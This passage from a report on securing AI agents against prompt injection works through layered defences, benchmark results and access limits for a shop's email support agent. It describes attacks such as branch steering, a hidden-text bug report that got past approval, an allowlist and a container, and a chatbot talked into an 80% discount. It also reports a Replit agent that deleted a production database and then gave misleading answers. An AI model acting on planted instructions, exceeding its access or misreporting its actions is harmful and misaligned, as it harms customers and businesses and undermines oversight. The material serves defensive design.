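### Tasks whose plan depends on the text

Most of the failed tasks in these tests failed because they turned out, partway through, to need a step that was not in the plan. This would often happen to the shop's agent, because it cannot determine whether a customer wants a refund, a replacement or a tracking number until it has read the email.

A plan can allow for this with branches. The quarantined model sorts the email into one of a few categories, and the program follows the steps written for that category. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake button can lead such an agent to take a dangerous branch already in its plan.

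Anyone can send the shop an email that belongs in the "damaged goods" category, so the shop has to make every branch safe for any customer to trigger. The refund branch therefore still needs the gateway's limits.

FIDES instead lets its planner read the hidden text if it has to. Its context then counts as untrusted, and the planner can take consequential actions only if somebody approves them. That would suit unusual emails, which the employee would probably want to see anyway.

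### Writing the rules, and harm that obeys them

Somebody must decide who may read each kind of data and which calls count as consequential, and update these decisions whenever a tool changes. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he finds such policies difficult and worries about leaving them to ordinary users. The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because it writes code to handle the result before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks.

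The shop has only four tools, so this is perhaps a few days' work. But the labels have to be fine enough to separate the order from the staff's notes. If the database connector returns both as one value, the program will either block every reply or leak the notes.

Even correct rules allow some harm. A planted instruction can make the quarantined model promise a delivery date the shop can't meet, or add a malicious link to the draft. The reply goes to the right customer and contains only data she may see, so both the plan and the labels permit it. Ordinary code can remove links, but the shop has no equally simple check for a false promise.

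These designs also trust the user and the tool descriptions. They offer no protection if an employee pastes in an attacker's request, because the planner will write a plan to carry it out. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that label tracking in CaMeL's interpreter, on which theirs is based, can miss indirect influence. If an untrusted email determines whether the program changes a value, that value may keep its trusted label.

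### What products use

By late 2026, products had mostly adopted the simpler controls. Zhou and colleagues describe network and file sandboxes as common in production systems, and cite a feature of Google's Chrome browser that limits which websites its agent can read or change. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user about the others. The results for CaMeL, FIDES, Prudentia and ELBA come from research benchmarks, which don't show how well such systems would handle years of disorganised customer email.

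A paper on design patterns for agents, which Willison reviewed in June 2025, argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. It recommends asking which more limited agents can do useful work safely.

The shop's agent handles perhaps half a dozen kinds of request, so a developer can apply CaMeL's main idea without using CaMeL itself, by writing the plan for each kind in advance. A model without tools reads the email, picks a category and drafts the reply, while ordinary code looks up the order and sends the reply. Emails that fit no category go to the employee.

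## Tests of several layers together

The shop could filter its email, sandbox the laptop and check every call at a gateway, all at once. How much each layer adds depends mainly on whether it stops attacks the others miss.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose that, tested alone against the same 1,000 attacks, one layer misses 100 (10%) and a second misses 50 (5%). If the failures are independent, the second layer misses 5% of the 100 attacks that get past the first, so five attacks succeed (0.5%). If all 50 attacks that the second layer misses also get past the first, 50 succeed (5%), and the shop would be just as safe with the second layer alone.

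In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A vendor's published miss rate usually covers all attacks, whereas the last term covers only those that get past the first layer. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' failures raises their combined miss rate to about 1.2% of attacks, more than twice the rate for independent failures.

Two text classifiers are likely to fail together because they process the same text and are often trained on similar collections of known attacks. Both may miss an attack that resembles an ordinary complaint. A permission rule doesn't depend on wording, so if the database returns only the order under discussion, no rephrasing will produce the customer list. A classifier and a permission rule can still miss the same attack, such as a polite but false claim that a lamp is broken.

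*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether fixed rules and model-based checks on agents fail independently. It cites an old software engineering study in which Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to do the same job failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One reason is that some attacks are hard for every defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this for jailbreak defences. The most similar pair were two classifiers that read the internal activity of the same model and were trained on the same examples. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, only slightly above the study's baseline of 0.620 without any shared mechanism. Even two defences that work very differently may therefore fail on the same attacks, so the shop has to measure the overlap.

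### Four defences on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences both separately and together. Their system has six agents that analyse companies' financial filings. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 attack texts each. At first, the only protection was a set of instructions in the agents' prompts. They then added:

- **Message signing:** each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of where it came from.
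- **Sanitising:** every message has to pass checks on its format and length, and a small classifier looks for instructions in it.
- **Role-limited tools:** each agent can call only the tools its role needs.
- **Anomaly detection:** a separate monitor flags unusual patterns of messages between agents.

The table gives attack success rates by where the attack enters or what it targets.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All 14 routes |
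|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% (reported as 4.2%) |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences together. The last column weights each category by its number of routes. This reproduces the 31.2% but gives 3.2% instead of 4.2%, a difference the paper does not explain. Both figures are far below the result for any single defence.

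The defences tended to miss the same attacks on the orchestrator. If they had failed independently, about 1.3% of these attacks would have succeeded, but the measured rate was 3.4%. In the other three categories, the combined defences did slightly better than independence predicts, but there were too few attacks to conclude much from this.

Role-limited tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but they lowered the overall success rate the least. A hijacked agent can still misuse its own tools and pass false results to other agents. The shop's refund rule therefore checks the amount and the card as well as the caller.

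The large effect of message signing is harder to explain. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent tricked by a planted instruction can still sign a message that repeats it. The result must therefore depend heavily on how the receiving agents used the record of origin, and the paper describes that use only briefly.

Results from one system are weak evidence about others. The researchers refined their attack texts to get past the prompts, but not to get past the four defences. They used models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest success rate among the three. They did not report how much legitimate work the protected system completed. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and these errors add up over a job with many messages.

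The shop has a single agent, so it has no messages between agents to sign or monitor. The closest comparison is the column for tool outputs, where sanitising provided most of the protection.

### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers usually test which parts of a defence matter by removing one part and repeating the test, a method called ablation. *AgentVisor* (2026) has three checks on an agent's proposed actions. Direct prompt injection succeeded 38.95% of the time without the check that an action suits the task. Indirect injection succeeded 13.33% of the time without the check for the influence of untrusted content, and 8.89% of the time without the check for altered arguments.

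The same study tested *AgentVisor* with and without its usual recovery step, which removes the attacker's task and lets the agent continue with the user's. With recovery, the agent completed 85.56% of its tasks during direct attacks and 66.67% during indirect ones. When *AgentVisor* only blocked, those figures fell to 0% and 13.33%.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured the conditional rate used in the formula. A check on the agent's answers stopped about 60% of the attacks that had already got past a content filter and a set of guardrails. On its own, the content filter reduced the success of simple attacks by 78%, but reduced the success of sophisticated attacks by only 42%.

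*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested all seven combinations of three layers on a chatbot that answers from documents. With all three, attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time, less often than with any two. Adding the first layer, a classifier, also lowered the false alarm rate from 7.4% to 4.8%. An extra filter would normally add false alarms, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

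Removing a layer can also give a misleading answer. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a gateway they had built themselves, using 25,000 prompts. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline prompts to a classifier. The effect of switching that classifier off depended on what happened to those prompts:

| What happens to borderline prompts | Decisions that change |
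|---|---|
| They continue as if the classifier had allowed them | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as malicious | 12 |

The researchers then replaced all of the classifier's answers with "malicious", and then all of them with "harmless". The system's decisions differed between the two versions on only 152 prompts, all of them attacks, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than 152 decisions. A much stronger classifier made almost no difference. The researchers also reviewed 19 layered defences. Sixteen had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contribution, but none of the 19 had been tested by replacing a part's answers with a constant.

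Before the shop tests its defences without the email classifier, it should therefore decide whether borderline emails will go to the agent or to the employee. Depending on that choice, the classifier could look essential or useless.

A test of several layers should record where each attack stops. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops, a control outside the model blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. An attack success rate of zero can come from any mixture of the first three. If the model refused every time, the test provides no evidence about whether the gateway would have blocked the attacks.

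*The Same Zero* (2026) compares two pairs of defences. One pair combines a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter, and the other combines a check against the user's intent with fixed limits on a tool's arguments. The researchers wrote down five predictions before running a new set of attacks, and all five proved correct. The keyword filter missed an attack that used an action word outside its list, while the argument limits blocked every variant.

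### Different defences on the same tasks

*Kairos* (2026) presents a defence that checks an agent's actions at the system's boundary, and compares it with several alternatives on AgentDojo. The defence cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without it. With defences that only changed the prompt, 36% to 47% of attacks still succeeded. A text classifier reduced attack success to 15.4%, but the agent then completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

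The ranking changed on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Progent, another system-level defence, had done nearly as well as *Kairos* on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn an agent with Progent completed only 5.8% of its tasks under attack. *Kairos* still kept the attack success rate to 1.7%, but an agent using it completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.3% when the only defence was to repeat the user's request.

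*DefenseComposer* (2026) tests 66 single and stacked defences on one set of tasks. The unprotected agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One defence used alone lowered attack success to 6.2% and task completion to 72.5%. Another lowered attack success to 4.2% and task completion to 52.5%. The researchers also examined 38 ordinary tasks that failed under a stack of four defences, to separate problems caused by individual defences from those caused by combining them. Kim and colleagues note that a sanitiser, for example, may strip out safety instructions that a later check relies on.

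At the endpoint, *AgentBouncer* (2026) controls the system calls that a coding agent's programs make. It reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59% across 340 attacks, and the agent still solved 62 of 85 ordinary coding tasks. With one alternative to AgentBouncer, the agent solved only one task.

*AgentBouncer* and *Kairos* faced different attacks on different kinds of agent, so *AgentBouncer*'s rate of 10.59% does not show that it is weaker. The shop also cannot multiply the two rates to predict how the defences would work together. None of these comparisons appears to test an endpoint sandbox, a filter on incoming text and permissions inside the services on the same tasks. Most of the tests also use attacks that nobody adapted to the full stack, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than in the tests.

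### Two products under skilled attack

Penetration testers do adapt. In 2025 Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary products, whose badly configured containers are described earlier. The first was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. A single malicious bug report could get past three layers:

1. **Human approval.** The owner of the code starts the assistant by tagging a report, and the developers treated the tag as consent to everything that followed. But a report can contain text that does not appear on the page, and the assistant read it.
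2. **A list of approved commands.** Some approved commands have little-known features that can start other programs. Once a command matched the approved list, the assistant didn't check it against the forbidden list.
3. **The container.** The testers opened a connection from it to their own server.

An attacker who can try repeatedly can work on getting past each layer in turn, so the failures may not be close to independent, even though these layers failed for different reasons. The assistant made this easier by posting detailed replies even when an attack failed, and anyone could practise in their own repository first.

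The second product was a platform where customers build their own agents. When the testers asked an agent for code that would open a connection to their server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without the model, so the model's safety training offered no protection there.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four basic controls: isolation with limits on outgoing traffic, permissions that depend on the user and the task, cleaning of inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's steps. Access to the first product's code saved them time, but they believe an outsider could have worked out the same information. Penetration tests like these find real weaknesses but do not produce a success rate, so they cannot show how much each missing control would have helped.

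The team also reviewed the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw had many access rules and could run tools in containers, but by default its main session ran outside any sandbox with the user's own rights. A hijacked agent could therefore change OpenClaw's settings and switch off the other defences. The rules were also so complicated that users could easily weaken them by mistake.

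### Which defences agents have

The March 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues includes a check of six open-source agents, three for coding and three for the web. The table counts partial support as well as full support.

| Defence | Agents, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Checks on the agent's output or actions | 6 |
| Activity logs | 6 |
| Filtering of incoming content | 3 |
| Human approval | 3 |
| Protection of credentials | 3 |
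| Separate privileges for different parts of the agent | 2 |
| Access control | 1 |
| Information-flow control | 0 |
| Identity management | 0 |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof of security properties) | 0 |

The coding agents all ask for human approval but do not filter incoming content. The web agents filter incoming content but do not ask for approval, although they handle purchases and private accounts. None of the six agents automatically searches its logs for suspicious behaviour. Six agents are too few to represent the market, and Kim and colleagues note that these projects change quickly.

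*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) covers 70 projects, 67 of them open source. AI agents helped to search the code, researchers made the final judgements, and a second check of 15 projects matched 94% of the original entries. In 17% of the projects, the agent's tools ran with no isolation at all. Another 45% used only separate processes, 31% used containers and 7% used WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. Two in five projects kept no record of security events.

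Wei also reports that every project with containers had a policy engine to decide which actions to allow, compared with 23% of the others. This comparison may be unreliable, because the paper gives the share of projects with both features as 89%, which is impossible if only 31% use containers.

The largest review, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), scores 100 agents using public evidence. It rates only 11% as both capable and well defended, and finds that 98% combine private data, untrusted input and the ability to act. All three lead authors are affiliated with Adversa AI, which sells AI security. They did not attack any of the agents, so their estimate that sandboxing cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 comes from their scoring method, not from a measured drop in successful attacks.

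Only 17% of the credit that Neelou and colleagues gave for defences rests on public evidence such as published research, inspectable code or compliance documents. They advise buyers to ask for test results that show a control blocking an attack, because some products detect attacks without stopping them.

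## A worked set of access limits for one agent

Before the shop can test whether a control blocks an attack, it has to write down what the control should block. The specification below does this for the support agent. The amounts are illustrative and assume 500 emails a day and a typical order of about £30.

Most of the limits refer to the current order. Before the model reads an email, ordinary code starts a new session with no memory of earlier customers, matches the sender's address to an open order and gives that order's number to the controls. If the sender has several open orders, the email has to contain exactly one of those orders' numbers. If it doesn't, the employee picks the order.

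| | Mailbox | Order database | Payment service | Web | Laptop files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | Read the current email and reply to it | Read | Refund | Read a parcel's status and delivery date | Read templates, write drafts, add photographs |
| Limits on arguments | No links or attachments; no amount of money that the shop's records don't support | The current order and its customer, without staff notes | The current order; the original card; £50 per order in total, and never more than the customer paid | Ordinary code builds the address from the parcel number | Three folders, with no drafts or photographs from other orders |
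| Credential and lifetime | Token for this mailbox, 5 minutes | Read-only account; the connector holds the password, which changes every 30 days | Token naming the employee and the agent, 5 minutes | None | None; access ends with the session |
| Allowed destinations | The customer's address in the shop's records | The shop's database | The shop's payment server | The courier's tracking site | None |
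| Rate limit | 1 reply per email, 600 a day | 10 lookups per email | 40 automatic refunds and £500 in any 24 hours | 3 requests per email | 20 MB of new files per email |
| Approval | The employee, if a reply fails a check | None | The employee, above £50 or a daily limit; a second employee as well, above £200 | The manager, for a new site | The manager, for a new folder |
| Enforcement point | Gateway and mail service | Database | Gateway and payment server | Proxy outside the sandbox | Sandbox |

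The shop's payment server, which checks the token and holds the payment key, also refuses to refund more than £2,000 in any 24 hours, whoever approved the refunds.

The gateway denies anything not listed in the table. The agent has no shell and cannot create discount codes or change an address. In this first version, it cannot cancel shipments either, even for a manager.

The £50 limit applies to the total the agent has refunded on an order, so splitting a large refund doesn't get round it. The folders change with each email because drafts and photographs are customer data too. If they stayed the same, a planted instruction could make the agent quote the previous customer's draft.

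Limits on refunds do not stop an agent from making promises to customers. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount code after an hour of persuasion. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. In this example, the shop's gateway holds back any reply containing an amount or percentage that does not match the order's price or a logged refund. A promise without a figure, such as a free replacement, would still get through.

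### Three cases

Suppose a stranger sends the delivery complaint with the planted request for the customer list. The sender's address matches no order, so the database returns nothing. The agent has no list to send, and its draft goes to the employee because there is no customer address to reply to. If the attacker has bought something from the shop, the agent can read only the attacker's own order.

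The attacks that remain possible would mostly waste the employee's time. An attacker who knows a real customer's address could forge it and make the agent refund up to £50 on her order. The refund would go to her card, so the attacker would gain nothing, but the shop would lose the money.

Suppose an employee, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, pastes in a prompt that tells the agent to copy passwords and customer records to an outside server. The file and network limits stop the theft because the agent's environment contains no passwords and the proxy allows requests only to the courier's site, at addresses the agent does not write. If no email is open, the database also returns no customer records.

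If a customer's email is open, the pasted prompt can still make the agent send that customer a misleading reply or refund up to £50 on that order. It could also persuade the employee to approve a refund of up to £200. The limits apply only to this agent, so the employee could paste the same prompt into another program that has none of them.

A model can also refund the wrong order without any attacker, for example by reading 1042 as 1024. Order 1024 is not the current order, so the gateway denies the refund. After three denials in an hour, a circuit breaker switches the refund tool off until the employee has checked the log. Podala Narasimha recommends circuit breakers and counts harm from model error as a separate threat. *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, gives the example of a Taco Bell agent that ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session without being hacked.

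The circuit breaker does not help if the mistake is in the shop's own matching code. Suppose an update makes that code pick the newest order whenever a customer has several. The agent then refunds one customer after another for £50 orders that arrived in perfect condition, and every refund passes the gateway's checks. Only the daily limit stops this. After ten refunds the total is £500, and the eleventh goes to the employee.

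### The most that refund errors can cost in a day

Forty refunds of £50 would come to £2,000, so the limit on money takes effect before the limit on the number of refunds:

largest automatic loss = min(40 × £50, £500) = £500

Employees could also approve mistaken refunds that the gateway has escalated. The payment server limits automatic and approved refunds together to £2,000 in any 24 hours, so approved refunds can add at most £1,500. The £2,000 limit holds even if somebody breaks the gateway's rule. If the price of each order were the only limit, an agent that refunded a £30 order for each of 500 emails would cost the shop £15,000.

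An ordinary day would cost far less. If the agent makes 20 small refunds averaging £18 and gets 2% of them wrong, the expected loss is 20 × £18 × 0.02, or £7.20. The caps limit the loss on the rare day when the agent repeats the same mistake.

The total loss also depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. A fault that runs for five working days could cost £2,500 in automatic refunds. The employee should therefore compare each day's refunds with the complaints behind them before she goes home. The shop may recover some of the money, since it knows which customers received it, but it cannot count on this.

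### How the limits change as trust grows

The specification describes an agent that already acts within caps. The shop should reach that point in stages.

| Stage | Replies | Refunds | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The employee writes them, using the agent's summary of the order | The employee makes them | 100 summaries in a row without a wrong order |
| Propose | The employee checks and sends the agent's drafts | The employee checks and submits the agent's proposals | 300 proposed refunds in a row without a wrong order or amount |
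| Act within caps | The agent sends those that pass the checks | Up to £50 per order and £500 a day; the employee checks all of them the same day | Three months without a serious error |
| Act with later review | As before; the employee reads 20 a day, chosen at random | Up to £100 per order and £1,000 a day; the next morning, the employee checks all those above £50 and one in five of the rest | |

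The figure of 300 proposals comes from a standard rule in statistics. After n cases without an error, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n, and 3/300 is 1%. At 20 small refunds a day, the shop needs 15 working days to collect this evidence. To show a rate below 0.1%, it would need 3,000 cases and 150 working days.

These cases measure honest mistakes and probably include no attacks, so a clean record is not evidence that the agent would resist one. The shop should therefore relax only the limits on amounts and the approval requirements as trust grows. The rules on recipients, database rows, cards and network destinations should stay the same at every stage.

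The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends the same kind of progression, in which organisations add access and autonomy in phases, keep evaluating the agent, and withdraw autonomy after failures. At the shop, a message to the wrong person would return the agent to proposing. So would a new version of the model, because the earlier record belongs to a different system.

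Different actions can be at different stages. Podala Narasimha raises an agent's autonomy according to the risk of each action, so the shop could let the agent send delivery updates while it still only proposes refunds. Later review is riskiest for actions that nobody can reverse, such as refunds and emails. The shop should use it only if it can afford to lose the full amount of the cap. Random checks can also miss a fault. If ten small refunds in one day are wrong and each has a one-in-five chance of being checked, the checks will miss all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

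The reviewer should work from the payment server's log, not from the agent's account of what it did. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an agent at the coding company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

### Useful work the limits block

Each limit also stops the agent from doing something a customer or employee might reasonably want.

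| Limit | Useful work it blocks | What the shop does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only to the address in the records | Answering a customer who writes from her work address | The employee confirms who she is and sends the draft |
| One order per email | Noticing that many customers received the same faulty lamp | A separate program counts complaints by product, without customers' names |
| £50 per order | Refunding a broken £70 lamp | The employee approves the refund |
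| No links or attachments | Sending a returns label | Ordinary code attaches the label for the current order |
| The courier's site only | Looking up the lamp's manual on the maker's website | The shop saves common manuals among its templates |
| No memory between emails | Remembering that a customer prefers evening deliveries | The employee records the preference in the order system |

The second row shows why it is worth asking what a limit blocks. An agent that starts afresh with each email would answer 30 complaints about the same lamp with an apology each time and never notice the repetition, whereas a human assistant would tell somebody.

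### Granting an exception

Some blocked work is too urgent to wait for a new rule. Suppose the courier's van crashes and 60 customers receive broken lamps that cost £20 each. The refunds come to £1,200, more than twice the daily cap. The employee could approve the excess one by one, but by the fortieth nearly identical prompt she would hardly be reading them. Instead, the manager could grant the agent an exception:

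```
orders:      the 60 orders on the damaged van
permission:  refund up to £20 per order to the original card
budget:      £1,200, separate from the ordinary daily limits
reason:      courier accident
granted by:  the manager
expires:     18:00 today
```

The gateway enforces every line. The exception raises the total the agent could refund automatically that day from £500 to £1,700, which is still below the payment server's £2,000 limit. If the manager had switched off the £500 cap instead, a planted instruction in any other email that day could have made the agent refund more than £500.

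At 18:00 the gateway automatically stops applying the exception. Refunds still waiting follow the ordinary rules. If the manager needs more time, she has to grant a new exception.

The manager grants exceptions on an administration page that neither the agent nor the employee's account can reach. Otherwise, a pasted prompt could lift the limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise against letting agents change their own privileges, and recommend that any delegation carry an expiry time and a record of who granted it. If she grants the same exception three times in a month, the ordinary rule is probably wrong and she should change it.

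### Where the guidance agrees

Two other documents are useful for comparison. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025) lists the most serious security risks for agents. It comes from the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

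All three recommend minimal access, isolation, logs and human approval for actions with serious consequences. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone and supports fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, where planted text can't override them. The shop's specification is based on this advice. Bhavsar and colleagues, in their account of OWASP's entry on tool misuse, recommend giving each tool a profile with its scope, maximum rate and allowed destinations. The shop's table has a row for each of these.

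The shop can also check for gaps against *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which links most of its ten risks to real incidents. The shop's three cases cover hijacked goals, misused tools and people who trust an agent too much. The shop has only one agent, so it need not worry about insecure messages between agents. The most important risk missing from the table is a compromised supplier. A malicious database connector would run on the laptop outside the agent's sandbox, so the shop still has to vet the connector and pin its version.

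Fidelis Security illustrates tool misuse with a support bot much like the shop's. The bot is meant to look up orders, but it can also issue refunds because its token grants more access than the task requires. The shop avoids this by using a read-only account for orders and a separate token for refunds.

### Where it differs or stays vague

The documents disagree most about which tasks to give an agent. The Australian-led guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a task instead. On a strict reading, this rules out the shop's agent even in its read-only stage, because customers' names and addresses are sensitive. But the same guidance explains how to control high-impact actions, and its examples include agents that handle refunds and approve payments. It does not define "low-risk", so the shop cannot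 tell from the text whether a £50 refund qualifies.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves more to the deployer's judgement. It presents avoiding Willison's lethal trifecta only as an option for riskier uses. For an email agent, it suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. The shop gets most of its mail from strangers, so it leaves out the first measure and uses versions of the other two.

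OWASP adds a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. It differs from least privilege, which concerns access. At the propose stage, the shop's agent sees the same orders as it will later, but it has less autonomy because the employee takes every action.

Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports that OWASP wants permissions tied to one task and a limited time, with authorisation for every action. This doesn't require a person to approve each action, because code can authorise every call, as the shop's gateway does. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that approvals people click through may create an illusion of oversight, and leaves the problem open. The Australian-led guidance recommends human approval at many points without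 addressing approval fatigue, but it states that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

That guidance also recommends controls that the shop does not use, such as a second agent that checks new tasks against policy and approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions. It cites no measurements for these, and the fixed rule is cheaper and more predictable for a refund under £50.

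The shop's database password lasts 30 days, although the agencies advise using short-lived credentials in place of fixed secrets. In their example of a related danger, a support agent checks permissions once at startup and keeps relying on that decision after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker eventually reaches billing and refunds. The shop's database checks every query from the agent, so a stolen password would not open the whole customer list by itself. But the password would still work until the next change, and a thief who could also set the current order could read the records one at a time.

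The Frontier Model Forum considers single-task permissions promising but awkward for recurring work, because users don't want to grant the same access every day. The shop avoids this because ordinary code can identify the current order and grant access to it automatically. A general assistant has no equally simple rule, because its next task could be anything.

Neither the Australian-led guidance nor the Frontier Model Forum's brief gives figures for a spending cap, a token's lifetime or the number of approvals a person can handle. The right figures depend on the business, but a worked example would help a small company more than another recommendation to apply least privilege.

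### Who has to act

The two documents also use "developer" differently. The Australian-led guidance uses it for those who build agents, while the Frontier Model Forum mostly uses it for companies that build the underlying models.

| Job | Australian-led guidance | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model or agent resist planted instructions | Agent developers and vendors | Model developers |
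| Vet connected tools | Agent developers and vendors | No single party, though some developers keep directories of vetted tools |
| Isolate the agent and limit its access | Vendors and operators | Deployers |
| Decide when a person must approve | Designers or operators | No single party |
| Grant and withdraw permissions | Vendors and operators | Users, with support from others |

The shop is the operator in the first document and the deployer in the second, and its employee is the user. The shop is therefore responsible for most of the table, though it may have no security staff. It cannot train the model, but it can choose one that resists attacks well and ask an agent's vendor which rows of the shop's specification the product enforces. The Frontier Model Forum represents the model developers, so assigning most of the fixed controls to deployers also suits its members. The assignment is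 still reasonable, because no model developer knows which refunds this shop considers normal.

Tool providers could enforce some of these limits themselves. A payment company could offer keys that allow refunds only to the original card, up to a daily total that the shop chooses. The shop would then have less need for its own payment server.

Two projects aim to make such rules easier to move between products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. Its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines the points at which an agent's platform lets outside rules intervene, so that the same rules can work on several platforms. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has a similar name and purpose. Microsoft complains that companies scatter their rules across prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines.

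The shop's rules are also scattered across a gateway, a database, a proxy, a sandbox and a payment server. A portable file could replace much of what the gateway does. The database's row rule and the payment server's £2,000 limit would still need separate work, because requests can reach those services without passing through the agent's platform.
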